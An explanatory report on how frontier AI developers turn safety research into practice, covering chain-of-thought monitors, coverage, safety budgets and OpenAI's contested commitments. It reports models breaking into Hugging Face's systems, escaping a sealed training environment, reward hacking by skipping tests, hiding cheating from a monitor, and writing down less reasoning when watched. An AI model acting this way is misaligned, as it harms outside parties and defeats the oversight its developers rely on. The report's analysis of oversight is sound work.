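# How AI developers adopt safety research, and what incidents change

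## From a research finding to a company's routine

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They also fund safety research, which produces knowledge, tests or tools for making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. This research protects people only once a company applies it to its own models, and a company can have a working tool without using it everywhere it is needed. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and had published research sixteen months before the incident showing that such monitors work. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that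 the monitors were not running on those tests.

### How a frontier developer is organised

A new model goes through roughly four steps: training, internal testing, internal deployment and release. In training, the model learns from very large amounts of text and then from practice on tasks. In internal testing, which overlaps with training, staff run evaluations, sets of tasks used to measure what the model can do and how it behaves. Staff usually run these in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the model's code can reach. In internal deployment, the company uses the model itself, for instance to write its own code. Companies also use some models this way that they never release. Release makes the model available to customers.

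OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups training and testing together as "research" and puts a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model to behave. Once employees start using a model for practical work, they may connect it to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Safety then depends more on the model's own conduct and on the controls around it.

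Risk begins before release, and some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited group of employees tried. They saw failures that had not appeared in the pre-deployment evaluations. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then partly restored access.

Several groups at OpenAI share the safety work, and outsiders cannot easily tell how it is divided. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which tested whether models could pose catastrophic risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.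 Other staff secure the computers or investigate alerts. However the teams are organized, a safety researcher with a good tool will often need the cooperation of the people who run the training jobs and the tests.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), safety advisers can recommend delaying a launch but cannot veto it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group; the framework expressly rules out a "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Still, OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

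The same document is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, such as cyberattack, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and the policy is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, citing both the July break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

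A safety measure is a specific test, monitor, training change or rule that a company uses to reduce risk. For example, a company might cut its training computers off from the live internet. A framework may call for many measures, and a company may also use measures that aren't in its framework.

### What a monitor looks for

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The grader, usually a program or another model, can reward only what it measures.

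A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score in an unintended way instead of doing the task. In experiments reported in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers gave a model an incomplete program and told it to make all the tests pass. In one case the model wrote a few lines of code that skipped the tests.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Forms of misalignment include reward hacking, deceiving users and entering computers without permission.

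Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second, automated system checks that reasoning, along with the actions, for signs of harmful intent or behaviour. In the 2025 experiments, the monitor was an ordinary OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with a simple prompt. It caught far more cheating with access to the reasoning than with the actions alone, largely because the monitored model often stated its plan outright in its reasoning ("Let's hack").

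In the same experiments, when the researchers lowered the model's reward each time its reasoning set off the monitor, the model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. A company that adopts this kind of monitoring must therefore avoid training hard against the monitor, which constrains the people who design the training as well as those who run the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, again found that reading the reasoning works better than watching actions alone and warned that this advantage may not hold with different training methods or larger models.

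### Five stages of adoption

In this report, a company has adopted a safety measure when it uses the measure by default in its own work and someone is responsible for it. Most measures go a long time without reaching that point, so it helps to name the steps. The five steps below are this report's own working scale, not an industry standard.

1. A finding: researchers have shown that something works.
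2. A usable tool: people other than its inventors can run it.
3. A trial: one team uses it on real work, for a limited time or on a limited part of that work.
4. A default: it runs unless someone switches it off, and a particular person or team answers for it.
5. An enforceable rule: someone has the authority to stop work that lacks the measure or fails it.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher at a frontier developer notices that a model usually writes about its attempts to reach a forbidden network before making them. She tests a second model as a monitor, and it flags 90 of 100 saved transcripts that contain such attempts. This is a good finding, but it has not made any training run safer, because the monitor has only read old transcripts.

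Turning a research finding into a monitoring tool takes a different kind of work from the research itself. Each team stores its transcripts in its own format, and the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose a company produces a million transcripts a day and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000. That makes about 1,000 false alarms a day, and people will soon stop reading them. An engineer adds a slower, more careful check that dismisses 99% of the false alarms, which leaves about ten a day. Real systems also have to handle large volumes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents went through tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. If the hypothetical company also publishes its tool so that a competitor can run it at little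 cost, the work becomes exportable research.

One training team then agrees to a month's trial. The monitor finds a dozen real attempts and a hole in the sandbox, and everyone is pleased. It also creates compliance overhead, the extra work that a safety measure makes for people outside the safety team. Somebody has to answer the alerts, and the run goes a little slower. Whether the company keeps the monitor depends partly on its safety budget, meaning how much speed, money, compute or product quality it will give up for safety. It also depends on routine details, such as which configuration file the team uses. When the month ends, the team starts a new run from an older file that doesn't include the monitor, so the monitoring stops without anyone having decided against it.

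Adoption comes at the fourth stage, when the company's training software starts the monitor with every new run and the safety team keeps someone on call for the alerts. It may still be partial if the people who run evaluations use other software that nobody has connected to the monitor.

The difference between a default and an enforceable rule matters when people disagree about whether to stop work. Suppose an alert arrives at two in the morning, during an expensive run, and the head of the run thinks it is probably false. If the monitor is only a default, the engineer on call can argue for stopping. Under an enforceable rule, she can stop the run herself, and no team can start one without the monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes something close to this. The company began requiring monitoring for all RL training and evaluations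 that involve tools, for models above a certain capability. When the most serious kind of alert comes in, the teams on call are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that until training runs meet the requirements, people "are unable to proceed with their workloads". However, "expected to" is weaker than "must", and a written power to stop work does little if the people who hold it are afraid to use it.

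The scale shows how firmly a company has committed to a measure, not how good the measure is, so a useless test can become a strict rule. A measure can also move down the scale, for example when the team responsible for it breaks up.

### Why coverage matters

Coverage is the share of relevant training runs, tests and uses to which a company applies a safety measure. It matters as much as the measure's quality, but research papers rarely report it because it depends on what the company does.

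Suppose the imaginary monitor catches 90% of the bad events it gets to see, and the company runs it on 40% of its workloads. If bad events are spread evenly over the workloads, the monitor catches

0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, or 36% of them.

Suppose a monitor covers 40 of every 100 bad events and detects 90% of those, for a total of 36. A year of excellent research that raised the detection rate to 99% would increase the total only to just under 40. Doubling the coverage with the old monitor would increase it to 72.

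This result depends heavily on the assumption that bad events are spread evenly across workloads, which is probably false in practice. A more general estimate multiplies the detection rate, here 90%, by the share of bad events that occur in the monitored workloads. A company that monitors 40% of its workloads would catch 72% of bad events if 80% of them occur there, but only 9% if 10% do. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitors on internal deployment and its leading RL runs, which it considered the highest-risk workloads. That is a reasonable way to use limited compute, provided the risks are ranked correctly.

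Any such detection rate is itself an estimate, because nobody has a complete list of the bad events. OpenAI found that its coding monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is reassuring, but employees report only what they notice. A better check is to review a random sample of what the monitor did not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the system as of October 2026, the company sends 5% of the traffic that its cheapest detectors do not flag to a more careful reviewer.

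Also, an alert prevents nothing unless someone acts on it in time. If the imaginary company's staff respond fast enough in half the cases, its 36% becomes 18%.

### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An event can be both. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an incident because the model went beyond its limits, and it also counts as a near miss because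 no serious harm is known to have followed.

A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger. OpenAI used the phrase for the July Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has set two different thresholds for catastrophe. Its Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The break-in fell far below both thresholds. Calling it a warning shot is a judgement about what it revealed, which can be correct even if no company changes anything as a result.

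## How a developer weighs a safety measure against its cost

Whether a company acts on a warning or a research result depends partly on the drawbacks of the new measure. A monitor uses computing power, a longer test delays a release, and cutting a training system off from the internet makes some work harder. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Redwood Research, 8 June 2026), Buck Shlegeris proposed a simple model of how companies weigh such drawbacks. Redwood Research is a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI and ways to reduce them.

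In the model, a developer wants its AI to be useful and will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, called its safety budget. People who want more safety can either find measures that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness or get the developer to increase its budget. A slightly larger budget might allow for a monitor, while a much larger one might mean not training or releasing a model whose risks the company can't control. An older essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, similarly distinguished technical work, which shrinks the trade-off between safety and efficiency, from social work, which gets people to accept it.

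Shlegeris allows for several meanings of "usefulness". It can mean speed, in which case a safety measure might set a developer back as much as slowing all its work by 20%. For a developer that fears its rivals, safety can mean the chance that its own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness the chance that no one else's AI causes one.

### A worked example

Shlegeris describes the model in words, but it is easy to write as a budgeting problem. Suppose that measure *i* removes *rᵢ* points of risk at a cost of *cᵢ*, and that *xᵢ* is 1 if the company adopts the measure and 0 if it doesn't. The company chooses its measures to

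maximise r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the safety budget.

This invented example compares three safety measures. A point of risk is a one-percentage-point reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, and the cost is how much a measure slows the company's research. The example assumes that the measures' effects add up.

| Measure | Risk removed | Slowdown | Risk removed per 1% of slowdown |
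|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 points | 1% | 4 points |
| B | 6 points | 3% | 2 points |
| C | 5 points | 5% | 1 point |

If the company accepts a slowdown of at most 5%, its best choice is measures A and B, which together remove 10 points for a 4% slowdown. Any pair that includes measure C would exceed the limit. If researchers cut the slowdown from C to 1%, all three measures fit within the limit and remove 15 points. The company can also remove 15 points by leaving C as it is and accepting a 9% slowdown.

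Smaller improvements may achieve nothing. If researchers cut the cost of C from 5% to 3%, the company still does best with A and B, so the advance doesn't change its practice. Raising the budget from 5% to 7% doesn't help either. With a budget of 8%, the company would choose B and C because together they remove 11 points, and it would drop A even though A is the best value of the three.

The combined effect of two safety measures is often not the sum of their separate effects. Two monitors that read the same transcripts will catch many of the same events, so the second is worth less once the first is running. Measures may even work against each other. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that* (simeon_c, 2026) argues that training a model to refuse dangerous requests under any pressure can make it behave erratically around anything that resembles them. That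 is one person's interpretation of one incident, but if it is right, a safeguard against misuse can add to misalignment. A company would then have to compare whole packages of measures, because the value of each measure would depend on the others.

### Four levels of caution

Shlegeris (2025) had earlier sorted developers into four "regimes" by how much caution they could manage. The post, *Ten people on the inside*, is mainly about what ten worried employees could do in a careless company.

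In the safety-case regime, the developer wants a convincing argument that the risk is very low. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean less than a 1% chance that the company's AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries fairly hard to get round the safety measures. The company decides how much risk it will accept, and that determines its safety budget, rather than the reverse. Shlegeris thought it pretty likely that competition would keep developers from holding themselves to this standard.

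A rushed reasonable developer takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to apply measures carefully or err on the side of caution. A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at applying safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them, so it probably gets less from each measure than the researchers who designed it would expect. In the existential-war regime, the developer is fighting an enemy and considers losing as bad as an AI takeover. It would accept far greater risks from its own AI and would be very hard to persuade to adopt any measure that slowed it down.

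### A reasonable developer in a hurry

The trade-off model works best for the rushed reasonable developer. In the 2026 version, this developer has exactly the same values and beliefs as the person pressing for safety, but it can't simply stop. For example, it may think it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. It would choose A and B in the example for the same reasons an outside safety researcher would. Shlegeris says thinking this way was a healthy exercise for him and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, since staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things.

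Taken literally, though, this situation gives outsiders no reason to push the company to accept more slowdown. Suppose measure C requires an extra 5% of slowdown. It would take 5 points off the risk from the company's own AI but add 7 points to the risk that a careless rival develops the technology first. A company that has weighed both risks correctly is right to refuse. Measures that cause less slowdown would still help it, and new evidence might change its mind, but pressure alone would make things worse.

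The case for pressure therefore depends on developers being less reasonable than this. That seems likely for most of them, because a company keeps much of the profit from moving quickly, while a catastrophe would harm everyone.

### What staff can bargain for

Shlegeris calls the other situation "limited political will", in which the company cares less about catastrophic risk than some of its staff do, either because it thinks a catastrophe is less likely or because it has different values. But it needs those staff, and they can threaten to quit. In the most efficient deal, the company agrees to changes up to a fixed total cost and lets the staff choose them. If the limit were 5%, the staff would choose A and B, as the reasonable developer would.

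The budget grows as more employees the company values join in. They may not need to make open threats, since managers can guess who might leave. Employees also know better than outsiders which requests are practical, and they can see whether the company keeps its word.

It is less clear how much staff can win. In the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*, one commenter thought Shlegeris had far overestimated the influence of safety-minded staff at a careless developer. Another suggested that a company might learn to avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment, because they keep causing trouble. Shlegeris said that most of the people he knew who had left over a lack of caution did so because they found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, not really as a protest. He added that most had not directly criticised their old employer. A third participant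 disagreed, at least about OpenAI, and counted about six people who had publicly criticised its attitude to risk as they left.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI itself carries out. IFP, a think tank, later counted over 1,300 signatories. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. So many employees could have considerable bargaining power, but here they didn't ask their employers for anything. They called for preparations for a possible later slowdown, which a company could support without changing its current plans.

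Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had more visible effects. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He gave up unvested stock options, and his posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, at least among American developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adopted another of Amodei's recommendations by committing to have independent safety auditors monitor his company, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. The July break-in at Hugging Face had already made both companies' safety practices a public issue, so Coxon's departure was probably not the only cause.

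This was very different from the private negotiation in Shlegeris's model. Coxon had influence because the public was listening, but he had no say over which measures the companies would choose. Most of the staff who could make a well-informed choice still work at the companies, and they say less in public. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* attributes this mainly to cultural pressure and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic.

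### Safety that other people can see

A company under pressure from the public, regulators or outside assessors tends to adopt the safety measures that those groups can see. Suppose an assessor gives the imaginary company 1 point of credit for measure A, 2 for measure B and 5 for measure C. C might score highest because it produces a long published test report, while A and B change training software that the assessor can't inspect.

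With the original costs and budget, a company that wants as much credit as possible will now choose C, because C earns 5 points of credit and A and B together earn only 3. The company spends its whole 5% and gets 5 points of real safety, when it could have had 10 for less money.

Changing the budget has odd effects in this case:

| Budget | Choice by real safety | Choice by assessor's credit | Real safety under the assessor |
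|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | A and B | A and B | 10 points |
| 5% | A and B | C | 5 points |
| 6% | A and B | A and C | 9 points |
| 8% | B and C | B and C | 11 points |
| 9% | A, B and C | A, B and C | 15 points |

With a budget of only 4%, the company can't adopt C, so it adopts A and B and gets twice as much real safety as it would with 5%. A successful campaign to raise the budget from 4% to 5% would therefore have done harm. It would be better to help the assessor understand measure B. If the credit for B rose from 2 to 5, A and B together would earn 6, and the company would choose them over C even with a 5% budget.

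Shlegeris thinks the model's main limit is that outside pressure is plausibly more important than the simple bargain with staff. He describes several ways such pressure can go wrong. Pressure from employees can also go wrong, because if many of them have strong but poorly considered opinions, the company will adopt the cheapest measures that calm them. Outside assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to an important audience. Lawmakers have to pick measures in advance and favour verifiable ones, and companies may lobby to change the details.

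A law that only limited the chance of AI takeover a company could impose each year would give the company a reason to find the cheapest measures that really worked. Shlegeris doubts that governments will pass such a law. He expects companies to impose risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and he thinks a government that believed those figures would do something much more drastic than set a limit. If a company does certify that it is below some legal threshold, he expects to think that its risk assessment is wrong.

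When the model fails in this way, Shlegeris suggests asking companies for particular actions and judging each request by its political feasibility. That depends on the cost to the company, but also on whether outsiders can understand the request, which groups happen to like it, and whether anyone can check that the company has complied. Researchers can also work on measures that still do some good when the company using them doesn't care much about safety. He sees this as one attraction of AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if an AI model is working against its developer. He thinks outsiders can test such safeguards more reliably than they can test whether a model has good aims.

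### Evidence of danger and a larger lead

Shlegeris gives two reasons why a developer might raise its safety budget, one of which is evidence. If a company shares its critics' values but thinks the danger is smaller, showing it that the danger is real should lead it to spend more. Unlike a threat to quit, evidence may even make the company grateful. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) treats the ability to track and forecast risk as a separate factor from progress in safety and the ability to restrain development. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

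Evidence also helps a developer spend its existing budget well. A developer has reason to accept more delay if it learns that its models are more likely to be plotting against it than it had thought, and it can spend the money on something else if it learns that they are less likely to be.

But Shlegeris expects the evidence to be confusing enough that developers can partly discredit the concerns. This seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model that OpenAI later held back. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), researchers who tested it found that it could tell it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI apparently didn't require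 the evidence of safety that a company in the safety-case regime would have needed, and released the model because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

One reply to *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that a careless developer might also stop its staff from publishing research on the dangers of its models, or from doing that research at all, while remaining sceptical of research from elsewhere.

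The other reason is a larger lead over competitors. Shlegeris argues that as a reasonable developer gets further ahead, it values extra capability less and will give up more speed for safety. Awkwardly, this implies that research to make AI more powerful can increase spending on safety. He adds that the effect is weaker than one might expect because advances spread to rivals, who learn from a company's products, hire its staff or talk to them at parties, or hack its systems.

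*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* uses a mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, safety tends to be higher when one competitor has an overwhelming advantage, for example because it can achieve the same performance at a much lower cost, and lower when the competitors are close together. A real company with an overwhelming lead might still be careless.

OpenAI's safety framework provides more direct evidence that competition can shrink a safety budget. 80,000 Hours noted that OpenAI changed the framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the example, a company with such a clause might have a safety budget of 9% while it is well ahead and 5% after a rival releases such a system. The company would then drop measure C, even though it still worked as well as before.

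### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

The example so far has left out that a company may use a safer model in more dangerous ways, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. *Notes on risk compensation* shows mathematically that this response can cancel some or all of the benefit of safety work, or even make things less safe overall.

Suppose the imaginary company adopts A and B, which together remove 10 points of risk, and then feels able to give its AI access to more of its systems. If the wider access adds 4 points, the company is still 6 points safer. If it adds 12, the company would have been safer without A and B. The worst case may be that safety research makes a dangerous project look just acceptable, and a developer goes ahead when it would otherwise have held back entirely.

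This objection applies mainly to the plan of making safety cheaper. How serious it is depends on how companies respond, which can't be determined mathematically. If a developer was going to give its AI wide access anyway because competitors were doing so, it can't become much more reckless, so A and B keep most of their value. Someone who wants to reduce risk might therefore ask a company to adopt the new measure and also limit how it uses its models.

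### Asking for larger sacrifices

Shlegeris has become less enthusiastic about safety measures that require little sacrifice from AI companies. He still thinks a few people applying them inside the companies could remove a good deal of risk. But he is now relatively more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices, and he worries that thinking from their point of view biased him towards finding the best things to do with little influence.

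Some evidence suggests that companies could do much more with existing measures. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies on how they manage AI risk. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 35%, but a company that combined the best practices in the industry would have scored 59%. At least one company was already using each practice behind the 24-point difference, so the lack of an invention can't explain it. However, these scores rate practices, and nobody knows how much risk the extra points would remove.

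According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt has written that a much larger effort, with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety, could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Few other industries would tolerate even that reduced risk.

A company could also temporarily stop training more capable models on its own. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that this need not be as costly as critics assume. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and move staff to alignment and product work. If the pause didn't lead others to stop, the company would resume training. This limits the cost, which makes a pause easier to fit into a finite safety budget.

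Geoffrey Irving doubts that it would be easier, as some people think, to get a company to promise that it will pause if its rivals do, because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies don't usually do. His own plan has a related difficulty, because the company would need to judge whether its pause was influencing anyone before deciding to resume.

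A government could also set the budget itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to devote set percentages of their computing power to safety research and to serving customers. Competitors under the same rule would all set aside the same share, so none would lose ground by complying. But the government would have to define safety research, and companies would have an incentive to count work that also improved their products. Under the proposal, the research would be transparent if possible, which would at least let outsiders see what companies had counted.

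## Why a company may fund safety research and leave its practice unchanged

When a company sets aside computing power for safety research, it funds only the first of the five stages of adoption, which is producing findings. The company can publish a finding, keep training its models as before, and still benefit from its spending.

### What a company gains from research it doesn't use

Safety research helps a company hire. Tomek Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic, joined OpenAI to study how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. Jasmine Wang returned to OpenAI after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni came from Apollo Research, a misalignment research group he helped found. OpenAI dismissed all three in autumn 2026, for reasons they dispute. Even so, their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, described the freedom to raise safety concerns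 and work with outside experts as part of what had made the company special.

A company can also use published safety work as a standard for judging its rivals. According to The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's release of its Grok model "utterly reckless". He objected that xAI had not published a system card, which is a report on a model's tests and safeguards.

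AI companies' expertise also gives them influence with governments. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but let the companies decide most of what the frameworks contain. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, attributes this partly to the companies' technical knowledge and partly to politics, since lawmakers had to work with the industry's existing approach to pass anything. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks broken safety promises.

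A company may also want a method ready for later. OpenAI was monitoring models' written reasoning for deception before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It then extended the monitoring to its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

Only this last benefit depends on anyone eventually using the research. A company can attract recruits and praise by hiring researchers or publishing their papers, even if its training teams change nothing. It may want all of these benefits and also intend to apply the results, but the size of its research effort is weak evidence of how it trains its models.

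### How many people work on safety

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a "rough estimate" of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. She thought investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat, a site that summarised the column, puts the number at about 373 full-time safety staff across four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

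This is about the best public figure available, and it isn't very good. The total depends on what counts as safety. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that many of its staff worked on safety, but his examples included hate speech and self-harm as well as biological weapons. A count by job title could miss someone who builds monitors for a training team, because their title may be engineer. Counting papers would miss a lot too, since OpenAI doesn't publish most of its safety work, according to French-Owen. A headcount also leaves out computing power, which a safety researcher may need more than another colleague.

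If Olson's figures are roughly right, OpenAI employed more than half of the safety staff in the count. Most of the cases below are also about OpenAI, partly because journalists watch it more closely than its rivals, but its large safety staff didn't prevent these problems.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, over four years.

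The team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team got its computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

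One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. The share in the New Yorker's account would fit the last reading. But OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, so it never reached the fourth year.

The promise also shrank relative to the company as OpenAI grew. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates OpenAI's computing power in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table applies two readings of the promise to those estimates. It assumes that the 2023 estimate is the amount OpenAI had "secured", but that figure would be too low if the promise included chips on order.

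| Year | OpenAI's computing power | 20% of the 2023 amount, as a share of that year's total | 5% of the 2023 amount, as a share of that year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Under the most lenient of these readings, OpenAI could have kept its promise while devoting only about 1% of its computing power to the problem by 2025. Promising a share of each year's total would have required far more computing power.

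Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted as a board member to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned and Sutskever stopped working at the company, which left the team without the only person with enough influence to get it more chips. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources spoke anonymously, many of them afraid for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to the article. But when Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

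OpenAI said it was closing the team to integrate its work more deeply with the company's other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). About 25 people moved to other groups. This could have helped adoption, because a researcher who works beside the people training a model doesn't have to persuade another department to try her tool. It also left no single team whose budget anyone could compare with the promise.

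By March 2026 OpenAI had closed another team, Mission Alignment, whose job was to keep the company's practices in line with its stated mission. The team had seven members, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). Closing so small a team can't have made much difference to the amount of safety research, but it left fewer people responsible for noticing when the company's practices departed from its promises.

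### Promises with disputed conditions

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of models at that level. OpenAI argued that the requirement didn't apply, and didn't claim to have met it.

The disagreement is over how to read two neighbouring columns of a table. One lists the required safeguards and attaches no further condition to the misalignment safeguard. The other describes the risk that models able to get past sandboxes and monitors could undermine OpenAI's control "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had intended the autonomy condition to apply to the safeguards too. It called its wording ambiguous and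 promised to clarify it in future versions.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project, which made the complaint, argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, also treated High capability in cybersecurity as enough to trigger the safeguards.

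The critics seem to be right about the text, because OpenAI's reading requires the reader to apply a condition from a different column. That reading does give the rule a sensible purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything.

Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff, including the Safety Advisory Group. According to the system card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body with early access, watched the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. This should have made OpenAI less confident that the model couldn't carry out an attack by itself, though it doesn't prove that the model could.

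OpenAI also handled two kinds of uncertainty differently in the same document. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It couldn't properly measure long-range autonomy either, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason to go ahead. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had warned about the second attitude a year earlier, when he criticized a company post that he thought demanded overwhelming evidence of imminent danger from anyone who wanted caution (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

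The argument resumed after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which the models reportedly worked on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*, Nolan (2026) reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The break-in involved newer models, so it can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

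SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, gave the dispute legal weight. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. Such a law gives companies a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, according to Gallagher, Anthropic published a thinner document for legal purposes and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's central commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

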